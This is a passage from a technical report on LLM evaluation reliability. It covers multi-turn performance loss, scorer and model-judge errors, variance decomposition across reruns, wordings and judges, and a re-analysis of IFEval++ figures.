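| Llama 4 Scout | 98.0 | 98.3 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
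| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |

These models score within four points of one another in single messages but up to 39 points apart in conversations. A benchmark of complete requests would give them nearly equal scores, however many requests it contained.

The number of turns alone doesn't explain the loss. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores didn't fall, presumably because they could translate each part without knowing the rest. But when later messages changed what the whole answer should be, splitting a request into just two parts caused a loss. Real users often leave things out at first. In a study by Chang and colleagues, which Laban and Hayashi cite, people who had to write a complete request to a chatbot in their own words included all the information only 34% of the time.

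In the summarisation task, the models had to stay within 300 words, which they mostly did in single messages but often failed to do in conversations. Laban and Hayashi shortened the long summaries before scoring them, so this failure to follow an instruction doesn't appear in their results.

### What the percentile gap measures

Laban and Hayashi also used the ten scores for each request to calculate aptitude (the 90th percentile) and unreliability (the 90th percentile minus the 10th). Aptitude was 16% lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition, and unreliability was 112% higher, at about 50 points. They conclude that in conversation, models lose some ability but much more reliability.

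Four of the six tasks use pass/fail scores, and with such scores this contrast depends heavily on the choice of percentiles. If a model passes two to eight of ten runs, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th percentile score is 0. If a conversation lowered a model's chance of passing from 95% to 60% on every request, aptitude would hardly change, but the share of requests with two to eight passes would rise from about 9% to 95% (calculated here). One could equally describe the same change as a 35-point fall in average performance.

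The gap also combines several sources of variation. The model samples its replies, and the simulated user varies the wording and order of the shards. Each reply also becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the conversation. In the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. Harder requests may lead to earlier attempts, so this comparison doesn't prove that answering early caused the lower scores.

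A smaller experiment, with 40 requests and 20 runs per condition, tested whether a lower temperature would solve the problem. The table shows unreliability in points.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 | GPT-4o at 1 | GPT-4o at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| Concatenated | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| Sharded, user at temperature 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
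| Sharded, user at temperature 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

For single messages, setting the temperature to 0 removed more than half of the gap. A gap of about 30 points remained in conversations, even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to the way a one-token difference in an early turn can grow over later turns. The simulated user responds to what the model writes, so such a difference can also change the user's messages.

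Replaying saved conversations would separate these sources. Rerunning only the final reply from an identical transcript measures sampling noise in that reply. Sending the same user messages from the start, while the model writes new replies, adds path effects. Letting the simulated user write new messages adds variation between users. With several user scripts u per request, several conversation paths h per script and several final replies r per path, the variance within a request is

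σ²(u) + σ²(h:u) + σ²(r:hu)

Laban and Hayashi's ten runs each used a new conversation, so they give only the total. Replaying saved messages has a drawback too, because a saved message may not answer a question in the model's new reply.

### Is mismatched intent the cause?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance falls but dispute that unreliable models are the cause. They write the probability of a response R to a conversation C as a sum over the possible intentions I of the user:

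P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known intention, and the second is its ability to infer that intention from the conversation. On this view, only the second suffers, because users leave out details and a model that aims to be helpful assumes what an average user would want. Neither larger models nor better training alone would then fix the problem, because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

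To test a remedy, they had another model rewrite each conversation as one complete request before the assistant answered. They tested GPT-4o-mini, which Laban and Hayashi had also used, and two newer models. They ran each request five times and revealed the shards in a fixed, logical order. The table gives average scores on the four pass/fail tasks.

| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded, then rewritten |
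|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 (calculated here from the task scores) | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The original finding therefore holds for both newer models, including one that reasons before answering, and a confusing order of shards can't be the main cause. The finding also fits the results in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their concatenated score.

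Rewriting helped a great deal, which counts against the claim that information is missing. The rewriting model had only the conversation and general guidelines drawn from a few example conversations, so much of what the assistant needed must have been in the conversation already. Laban and Hayashi found similar evidence when they ended a sharded conversation with one message restating everything the user had said. GPT-4o's average rose from 59% to 77% but was still 14 points below its concatenated score. Nothing was missing from the last message, so the earlier exchange must have caused some of the shortfall.

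The claim about training also looks too strong. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised Llama 3.1 8B's sharded accuracy from 44.7% to 71.7%. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, that models have no signal showing which earlier messages matter. The researchers labelled each shard with a relevance score before the final answer, and average performance rose in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. Their method also repeats the whole history at the end, so some of the gain may come from repetition.

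Mismatched intent and the influence of the model's own earlier replies are therefore probably part of the explanation, and a test of isolated prompts would miss both.

### Constraints that models can repeat but do not follow

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) examined conversations in which the user states every constraint at the start. Seven models developed research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight fixed constraints, such as resource limits or minimum sample sizes. In one condition, the user then wrote only "Continue." In another, the user pressed for changes, such as more novelty or an extra component. Both conversations had six turns, so the number of turns can't explain a difference in adherence between them. Pressure lowered adherence by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

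After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints, so that the question couldn't influence the proposal. The models could nearly always restate them. But as judged by Claude Opus 4.6, the final proposals from four of the seven models stretched or broke at least one constraint in more than half of the runs under pressure. The rate was 8% for GPT-5.4 and 93% for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these cases were stretches, not outright violations.

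Forgetting can't explain this result, but a misunderstanding of the user's priorities could, because a model might treat a request for another component as permission to exceed the budget. The conversation also accounts for only part of the failure rate. Gemini Flash-Lite had already stretched or broken a constraint in 42% of its first proposals, before any pressure, and this rose to 79% after the second turn. Scoring only the final turn would make all of these failures look like effects of the conversation.

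The rates also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals, every model's rate was higher, and the range moved from 8–93% to 42–99%. Both judges still found that pressure lowered adherence, and their estimates of the drop were similar for each model.

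## The case for checking the scorer first

Changing the judge in Kruthof's study showed that a compliance score depends on the scorer as well as the response, so a scorer's errors can look like a model's inconsistency. Some researchers want evaluators to check the scorer before they study runs, wordings or contexts, because a faulty scorer distorts the results of all three.

Suppose a model complies with probability p. The scorer wrongly fails a share a of the compliant responses and wrongly passes a share b of the others. The observed pass rate is then

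q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a model always keeps to its word limit but the scorer wrongly fails 5% of responses at random, two runs will get different scores 9.5% of the time (calculated here), making the model look inconsistent when it isn't.

Scorer errors can hide part of a real difference between two wordings or create a difference that doesn't exist. If the error rates a and b are the same for both wordings, the observed difference is the real one multiplied by (1 − a − b). If the error rates differ between wordings, a false difference can appear. For example, one wording of a multiple-choice question may lead a model to reply "B" and another to reply "the second option", and a program that looks for a single letter will pass only the first reply.

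### Rigid answer matching and prompt sensitivity

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors of this sort explain much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three small commercial models on six benchmarks. GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts into 12 templates, which differed in wording, answer-option labels and how they asked for a reply. They compared conventional scoring with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response was acceptable.

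On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings were also more consistent across templates with the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the same models under both methods.

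| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The three multiple-choice tests show the largest improvements, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Conventional scoring compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, whereas the judge scored what the model wrote. Switching to the judge therefore changed how the researchers obtained an answer as well as how they scored it. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, is a fairer test because both methods score written answers. The conventional method counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so it penalises synonyms. Replacing it with the judge made the rankings considerably steadier.

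A good checking program can be used instead of a model judge, as MATH shows. Its program simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and its rankings were stable without a model judge. A good program can also be safer, because changing the judge can change a model's apparent sensitivity. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ARC-Challenge answers had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when the model judged its own answers, but 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The results for the other six models hardly changed.

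Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. These marks agreed closely with the judge's, so leniency doesn't seem to explain the result. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. The other 27% had a mix of the two, but a single deviation among the 12 answers is enough to produce a mix. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of deviating, about 27% of questions would be affected (calculated here).

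### When strict matching is the right measure

None of these six benchmarks tests instruction following. For a factual question, a scorer should accept both "B" and "the second option", but if the instruction was to reply with a single letter, the longer reply breaks it and the strict program is right to fail it. For GPQA, Hua and colleagues told the judge to ignore all explanation. That makes sense for scoring correctness, but a judge with this instruction would also pass a response that broke a rule against explanations.

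A lenient judge can make a model look more consistent than it is by passing responses that fail. For example, if a model complies 90% of the time with one wording and 60% with another, a judge that passes every compliant response and half of the others would produce scores of 95% and 80%, which halves the difference. A smaller spread between wordings is evidence of better scoring only if someone has checked that the responses no longer marked as failures did comply.

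The strongest evidence that the scorer does not cause all wording effects is Zhan and colleagues' test of exact word counts. Compliance fell by as much as 30 points between wordings, although the same program counted the words throughout. Programs can also be wrong, as the faulty checks in IFEval show, but anyone can inspect a word counter and test it on a few difficult cases, such as hyphenated words and headings.

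### Judges that disagree about individual responses

Some requirements, such as avoiding harmful advice, need interpretation, so evaluators usually rely on model judges. Messing measured how much these judges add to the variance in a safety evaluation. The study collected four models' responses to each of 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. Removing three refusals left 141 pairs of prompts and stored responses. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each classified every pair as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judging prompt and three temperatures. Each judge repeated every combination eight times, giving 50,760 judgments in total.

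The interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges mostly agreed about the overall share of safe responses, which was 94%, but disagreed about which responses were unsafe. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the interaction still accounted for 33–45% of the variance, so the result didn't depend on one unusual judge.

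The small share for wording comes from five versions of the question put to the judges. Messing never reworded the prompts given to the four tested models, so the study doesn't show how those models would react to a paraphrased instruction. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also distinguishes between changing the tested model's prompt, which can reveal something about its behaviour, and changing the judge's prompt, which tests the measuring instrument. Even for judges, Messing regards the wording estimate as a lower bound, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and they may be more alike than wordings written by different people.

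The variance components also allow projections for other designs. Doubling the number of items would reduce the variance of the estimated safe rate by 38.7%. Using only one judge would increase it by 106%, because other judges' verdicts would no longer average out that judge's peculiarities. Five more repetitions would change it by less than 0.1%. Compared with one wording, one judge and one run, a design with three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full experiment would cut it by only 3% more, at 120 times the cost.

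Evaluators who ignore these sources report too much certainty. Messing computed a 95% confidence interval for each of the 45 combinations of one judge, one wording and one temperature, using only the spread between items. These naive intervals understated the standard error by 43% on average and contained the experiment's overall average only 80% of the time. Intervals that included the other variance components contained it 93% of the time. In a similar study of judges rating the political slant of texts, the naive intervals contained the overall average 49% of the time, compared with 93% for the fuller intervals.

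The exact shares depend on the measurement scale. Messing repeated the safety analysis on the log-odds (logit) scale, where the gap between 94% and 99% is about nine times as large as the gap between 50% and 55% (calculated here).

| Component | Share on the probability scale | Share on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Item × judge | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Repeated judgments | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
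| Hazard categories | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Item × wording | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Other | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The first figure is 44.2% here instead of 43.9% because this analysis excludes the average effects of judge and temperature from the total. The interaction is the largest component on both scales, but its share nearly doubles. Repeated judgments fall from second place to fourth, partly because the log-odds model assigns them a fixed variance by convention. The finding that judges disagree about particular responses is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much of the variance that disagreement explains.

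Better judges may not solve the problem. On 24 of the safety items, the interaction's share was 23.8% for the original judges and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With so few items, a few borderline responses could explain the increase, but it does not support the idea that weak judges caused the disagreement. In many of the disputed cases, the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. The requirement may be unclear in such cases, and a more precise definition might help more than another judge.

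Disagreement between verdicts can at least show which responses people should check. Messing compared judges with nine human raters on 50 responses about state institutions. The judges always matched the human majority on the one-third of responses where verdicts varied least across judges, wordings and temperatures, but only 55% of the time on the one-third where verdicts varied most.

In other evaluations, judges differ mainly in overall severity. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separated the effects of scenario, generated response and judge on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. For a single score, differences between scenarios caused the most variance. Averaging over the benchmark's scenarios reduces that variance but not the variance from a judge's severity, which made up more than 94% of the variance of the final score.

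### Stable verdicts based on unstable counts

Testing a judge by repeating its judgments can give false reassurance. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models write employee performance reviews and career statements from 80 invented profiles. The same four models then judged all 320 outputs at temperature 0, answering yes or no to questions about each instruction and giving a reason. Every judge assessed every output 90 times.

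The judges' verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average for both objective and subjective instructions, but their reasons were much less stable. For a 200-word limit, the reason was the word count the judge reported, and the most common count appeared in only 19% of runs on average. For the other word limit, it appeared in 30%. A judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and pass the text both times. When the judges had to find particular items, such as at least two project examples, their reasons were the same more than 90% of the time.

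These verdicts could be stable only because most texts were well clear of the limit. A judge whose count varies by ten words will always pass a text of 130 words, but may pass a text of 198 words on one run and fail it on another. Neither of Shergadwala's measures compares the verdicts with the true word counts, so 99% agreement doesn't mean 99% accuracy. Shergadwala recommends using code for anything code can check, such as word counts and valid JSON, and model judges only for qualities such as tone. For a word limit, code removes the judge's noise completely.

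Judges are much less stable when they have to choose between two good responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on each pair differed from the majority verdict. The order of the two responses changed at random, so this figure includes both sampling noise and any preference for the response shown first. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed for 76% of pairs, and switching to an equivalent judging prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. More repetitions would steady each judge's majority verdict but wouldn't resolve the disagreement between judges or prompts.

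More detailed instructions sometimes make judges less sensitive to small changes in their prompts. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with versions of a prompt that contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They measured how much the relation between ratings and estimated quality changed between versions, and treated values up to 0.10 as acceptable. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of conversations, detailed instructions lowered this figure from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.01. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the reasoning step raised the figure from 0.21 to 0.47. No judge met the researchers' standards on every criterion.

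### A language effect that may belong to the scorer

A scorer can also be perfectly repeatable and still produce a misleading variance component. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 responses from three AI services to questions about brands, asked in eight languages. A small classifier scored each response as negative, neutral or positive. In the full data, the language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance and the brand for 1.5%. Without the English responses, the language share fell to 5.1%.

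English responses made up only 13% of the total but received 591 of the 668 negative scores. They may actually have been more negative. But of the eight response languages, only English was in the classifier's sentiment training data, so the classifier may have missed negative passages in the others. It was trained for sentiment on tweets, read only the first 2,000 characters of each response, and could not identify which brand a criticism concerned. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

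Removing English reduced the total variance by 65%, so the language shares of 26.5% with English and 5.1% without it are shares of different totals, and the 21.4-point difference between them can't be attributed to English. The brand share rose to 2.2%, although the variance due to brands fell by nearly half. Żatuchin therefore reports the variances themselves, and the variance due to language fell by 93%. Leaving out any other language instead kept the language share between 26.8% and 28.0%.

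The same problem could arise in a study of instruction following. If a judge detects a polite tone more reliably in English than in Estonian, translating the instruction will appear to change the model's compliance even if its behaviour stays the same.

### Rescoring stored responses

To separate a scorer's noise from a model's, an evaluator can save the responses and score them again. For responses to the same prompt, the law of total variance gives

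Var(X) = Var(E[X | response]) + E[Var(X | response)]

The first term is how much the scorer's average rating varies from one response to another. The second is how much its ratings vary when it judges the same response repeatedly. An ordinary rerun produces both a new response and a new judgment, so it measures only the sum of the two terms.

With the invented variance components from earlier sections, two runs of the same prompt get different scores 9% of the time. Suppose a model judge produced those scores, and two of its judgments of the same stored response differ 4% of the time. For pass/fail scores, the variance is half the rate of disagreement, so the run component is 0.045. The judge contributes 0.020 of this and the model 0.025, which means nearly half of the model's apparent inconsistency comes from the judge.

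Published studies show that the noise from rescoring the same outputs varies greatly between judges and measures. *ReFigBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 score 10,000 stored outputs three times, and no system's average moved by more than 0.4 points. *GREP* (2026), which evaluates computer-generated rooms, repeated each judgment five times with identical inputs. The standard deviation for a typical scene was 2.9 points with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and 0.1 with Claude Fable 5. Evaluators who care about results on single instructions should report the noise in individual scores as well as in averages.

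Scoring the same responses with a second judge reveals differences that repetition with one judge can't. *MLIRBench* (2026) found that an alternative judge raised the models' scores on 900 stored responses by between 1.2 and 6.7 points. But 111 of that judge's 738 verdicts on programs that ran successfully contradicted themselves, so its higher scores weren't necessarily better. *WorldCast* (2026) rescored stored outputs with three judges, which changed the scores but largely preserved the ranking. It also generated all the outputs three times and scored them with one judge. The overall scores had standard deviations of at most 0.53 points, which includes the judge's noise because each new output received a new judgment.

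Agreement between judges isn't proof of accuracy either, since they may share an error. A program that miscounts words will make the same mistake every time, so its rescoring variance is zero. The remedy is for people to check a sample of responses from every wording and context, without knowing which condition each came from. Their labels give estimates of a and b for each condition, and rearranging the formula for the observed pass rate gives the corrected compliance rate:

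p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

In an invented example, a scorer passes 90% of responses to one wording and 80% to another. Human labels show that it wrongly fails 2% of compliant responses to the first wording and 12% of those to the second, and never passes a response that breaks the rule. The corrected rates are 92% and 91%, so almost all of the apparent wording effect came from the scorer's errors.

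Human labels contain errors too. In Kishore's simulated data, a single rater had a generalizability coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the average of three. So when a requirement needs interpretation, more than one person should label each response in the sample.

Stored responses also let researchers correct a scoring mistake after a study has ended. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that penalised AI agents for errors they had only reported in other agents' work. The researchers had three new judges, from companies that hadn't made the agents, rescore 1,832 saved outputs without seeing the experimental condition or the earlier verdicts. If they had generated new outputs, any change in the scores could have come from the agents as well as the judges.

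## How much comes from sampling and how much from rewording: published figures re-analysed

Rescoring stored responses separates the scorer's noise from the model's. The remaining inconsistency comes from rerunning prompts and from changing them, but few studies measure both effects on the same model with the same instructions. Dong and colleagues did so for four models, and their published figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the variance comes from each.

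### IFEval++: ten versions of every prompt

Their benchmark, IFEval++, takes the 541 prompts of IFEval and adds nine related prompts to each, which they call cousin prompts. A language model wrote these in three ways, with three prompts of each kind:

- **Rephrasing** keeps the requirement and changes the words. A request for a blog post of at least 400 words on sleeping well becomes a request for a blog-style article on the same subject, still with at least 400 words.
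- **Distractor addition** appends another requirement, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The scorer ignores the addition and checks only the original requirement.
- **Reconfiguration** changes the requirement itself, for example to around 450 words, and updates the scorer's settings to match. If a requirement has nothing to adjust, as with JSON output, the task changes instead.

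The third kind came from a pilot experiment on word limits. The researchers turned 48 IFEval prompts into templates and asked Qwen3-8B to write at least, at most or around a given number of words, which they varied from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many responses fail.

Automatically written prompts can contain mistakes, so a second model, GPT-5-mini, checked each one using the scoring code. To test it, the researchers planted errors in 3,900 prompts, and it caught all but five. Planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, so it may catch a smaller share of the latter. The researchers also fixed errors in IFEval itself. One original prompt asked for a letter at least six times, but the scorer required fewer than six. Another required the "#" character, which the scorer couldn't count because it accepted only letters.

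Reliable@k is the share of groups of k related prompts in which the model complies with every prompt. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts. Of the 46 models tested, GPT-5 did best, with an accuracy of 95.9% and a reliable@10 of 78.4%. Qwen3-0.6B did worst, with 58.0% and 22.2%. Dong and colleagues report the drops relative to each model's accuracy, as 18.3% and 61.8%. In percentage points, the drops are 17.5 and 35.8.

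Some drop from accuracy to reliable@10 is inevitable, because a model must pass all ten prompts in a group. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would have passed all ten in only 66% of groups (calculated here). It did better because its failures cluster in certain groups. Models differ in how much their failures cluster, so they rank differently on the two measures. Gemma-3-27B was 17th of the 26 open-weight models on accuracy but seventh on reliable@10.

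The gap between average compliance and compliance with all ten prompts also depends on the type of requirement. Averaged over six models, it was 3 percentage points for adding a title, 26 for word counts and 41 for writing entirely in capitals. On word counts, GPT-5 scored 96% for average compliance and 88% for compliance with all ten prompts, while Qwen3-32B scored 83% and 40%.

A smaller test compared the default system prompt with three personas, a Python programmer and a reminder to follow instructions carefully. The default generally worked best, the reminder didn't help, and some personas lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. One persona hurt Qwen3-8B considerably but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. The effect of context therefore depended on the model, but the results are benchmark averages and don't show whether a persona affected the same prompts in both models.

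### From pass rates to shares of variance

Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times at temperature 1 on four open-weight models and calculated pass^10, the share of prompts on which all ten runs complied. They treat pass^10 as a measure of stability under random sampling and reliable@10 as a measure of robustness to changes in the prompt. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, but an assumption about how pass rates vary between prompts puts them on a common scale.

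Suppose each prompt has its own pass rate p, and these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is μ = a/(a + b). The variance of p is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). Dividing this by the total variance, μ(1 − μ), gives the intraclass correlation between prompts:

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

The average probability that k runs of a prompt all comply is then

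E[p^k] = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next run complies, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors grow because each success makes it more likely that the prompt is an easy one. Written with the mean and the intraclass correlation, the factor after j successes is

(μ(1 − ρ) + jρ) / (1 − ρ + jρ)

When a study publishes both μ and E[p^k], only ρ is unknown, and a computer can find it by trial and error.

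Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 92.1%. If all prompts were equally hard for it (ρ = 0), all ten runs would comply only 44% of the time. If it always passed some prompts and always failed the rest (ρ = 1), all ten would comply 92.1% of the time. The published pass^10 of 85.6% corresponds to ρ = 0.72. On these assumptions, a second run complies 97.8% of the time after one success, and a tenth run complies 99.7% of the time after nine. The same calculation applies to the ten related prompts, with reliable@10 in place of pass^10. The last two columns of this table are this report's own calculations.

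| Model | Accuracy | pass^10 | reliable@10 | ICC, reruns | ICC, related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.1% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Run noise therefore accounts for 28–45% of the variance in single scores on the original prompts. The share of variance that persists falls to 31–39% when the prompt also changes. For Llama, the shares that persist across reruns alone and across both reruns and prompt changes are close to the 0.70 and 0.41 in the invented example used earlier to show how rerun agreement overstates reliability.

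Only three of the nine added prompts in each group are rephrasings, so subtracting one column from the other does not show that wording causes 41% of Llama's variance.

### Three rephrasings cost about as much as three reruns

Dong and colleagues also report reliable@4 for each kind of change, using the original prompt and its three variants of that kind. The fitted beta distributions predict how often four runs of the original prompt would all comply, which gives a baseline for these scores.

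| Model | Four reruns (estimated here) | Rephrasings | Distractors | Reconfigurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 60.1% | 50.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 74.5% | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 79.5% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

For all four models, complying with an instruction in four wordings was about as likely as complying with it four times in one wording. The intraclass correlations for the rephrasing scores are 0.77, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.63, close to the rerun values. Distractors and reconfigurations lowered the score by a further 5 to 10 points. So most of the gap between pass^10 and reliable@10 seems to come from prompts that ask for something extra or different.

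This doesn't rule out an effect of wording, because the two sets of responses came from different settings. The reruns used temperature 1, while the related prompts each got one response under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. A prompt that passes 95% of the time at temperature 1 would probably pass every time under greedy decoding, so the results for the related prompts lack some of the noise in the reruns. A real wording effect could have added about as much variation as greedy decoding removed.

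The size of the wording effect still has limits. If the greedy responses contained no chance element, wording would explain all the variance not common to the rephrasings, which is 23% for Llama and between 34% and 42% for the Qwen models. At the other extreme, a new wording may change the response only as a new random draw would, and the wording effect would be close to zero. Neither the published figures nor several greedy-length experiments can narrow this range, because that requires temperature-1 reruns for each rephrasing.

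One result suggests that chance plays a large part in the failures. When Dong and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt and rejected the poor ones, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the best open-weight model in the main test. This method can only help with prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

The rephrasings were also mild. They were written by a language model instructed to preserve the requirement, and a checker removed doubtful cases. Ordinary paraphrases of IFEval prompts don't seem to have a large effect on these four models, although Zhan and colleagues showed, using stranger wordings, that rewording can matter a great deal.

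### How far to trust these estimates

The calculation uses greedy accuracy as the mean, although the reruns took place at temperature 1, where average compliance may differ. If Llama's average at temperature 1 was 91.1% instead of 92.1%, the intraclass correlation for reruns would be 0.78 instead of 0.72, and if it was 93.1%, the correlation would be 0.65. Sampling error has a similar effect, because with 541 prompts the standard error of pass^10 is about 1.5 points, enough to move the correlation by about 0.06. A difference of about 0.05 between the correlations for reruns and rephrasings therefore means very little.

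The assumed mean matters even more for related prompts, because the variants may be harder than the originals. If Llama's average over all ten prompts was 2 points below its accuracy on the originals, the intraclass correlation would be 0.43 instead of 0.31. The distractor results show signs of this. The calculation for two prompts needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, because E[p²] is μ² plus the variance of p. It gives correlations between 0.44 and 0.48 for the four models when applied to the original prompt and one distractor variant. With three distractor variants, the beta calculation gives 0.28 to 0.43. A single beta distribution can't produce both sets of values, perhaps because the added variants were harder on average. The rephrasing results are more consistent. One rephrasing gives 0.66, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.61, and only Llama's value differs much from the one based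 on three rephrasings.

The word-count results avoid the problem of the mean, since the averages there appear to cover all ten prompts in each group. They imply correlations of about 0.34 for Llama, 0.22 for Qwen3-32B and 0.46 for GPT-5. But these estimates come from only about 50 groups, and GPT-5 failed in about six of them. The study also has no reruns by type of requirement, so it can't show how much of the inconsistency on word counts is noise.

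A low correlation among related prompts can reflect differences in difficulty rather than an unreliable model. For example, writing around 450 words is harder than writing at least 400, so a model may consistently manage only the second. The related-prompt column therefore combines the effects of run noise, wording, context and difficulty.

Finally, the four models that were rerun are all old. For GPT-5, the rephrasing scores imply a correlation of only 0.38, well below those of the four open-weight models, but without reruns we can't tell whether wording or noise is responsible. When a model fails only 4% of prompts, the estimate depends on a handful of failures.

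### Reruns and variants in the same experiment

Running every variant several times removes the mismatch in settings. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 136 families of four related prompts and ran each prompt six times, with no system prompt. The tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, are easy for people. Only 13 of the families test compliance with constraints such as formatting rules.

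Claude Opus 5.5 passed 91.2% of single runs, but its estimated probability of passing all four prompts in a family on four runs each was 63.0%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, these figures were 97.8% and 92.4%. Averaged over models, about half of the shortfall in this family score came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest from prompts that it failed on only some runs.

The beta calculation works better here because the mean and the four-run score come from the same runs. For reruns of one prompt, it gives an intraclass correlation of 0.78 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.93 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.61 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models (calculated here). For the top 12 models, Kelly and colleagues report much lower correlations, from 0.09 to 0.20, between results for different prompts in the same family. When one of these models failed anywhere in a family, it usually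 failed on just one of the four prompts and solved the other three on every run.

The variants differ in more than wording, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that small changes matter more than sampling. They may rename the people in a puzzle, reorder clauses or alter a picture, and the correct answer may change. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt within a family, which suggests that some variants were harder. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were few failures on the other three prompts.

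The researchers' selection of prompts also lowers the correlation within families. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it at least once. This removed families that are easy for every model, and with them much of the variance between families. A random sample of everyday requests would probably show more agreement between variants.

### The split depends on what is scored

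The shares of variation that come from sampling and rewording can differ sharply from one score to another, even when the prompts and runs are the same. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and ran each 100 times per model at the provider's default settings. An automated system rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5. The researchers also counted the ideas in each response, a measure psychologists call fluency.

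| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
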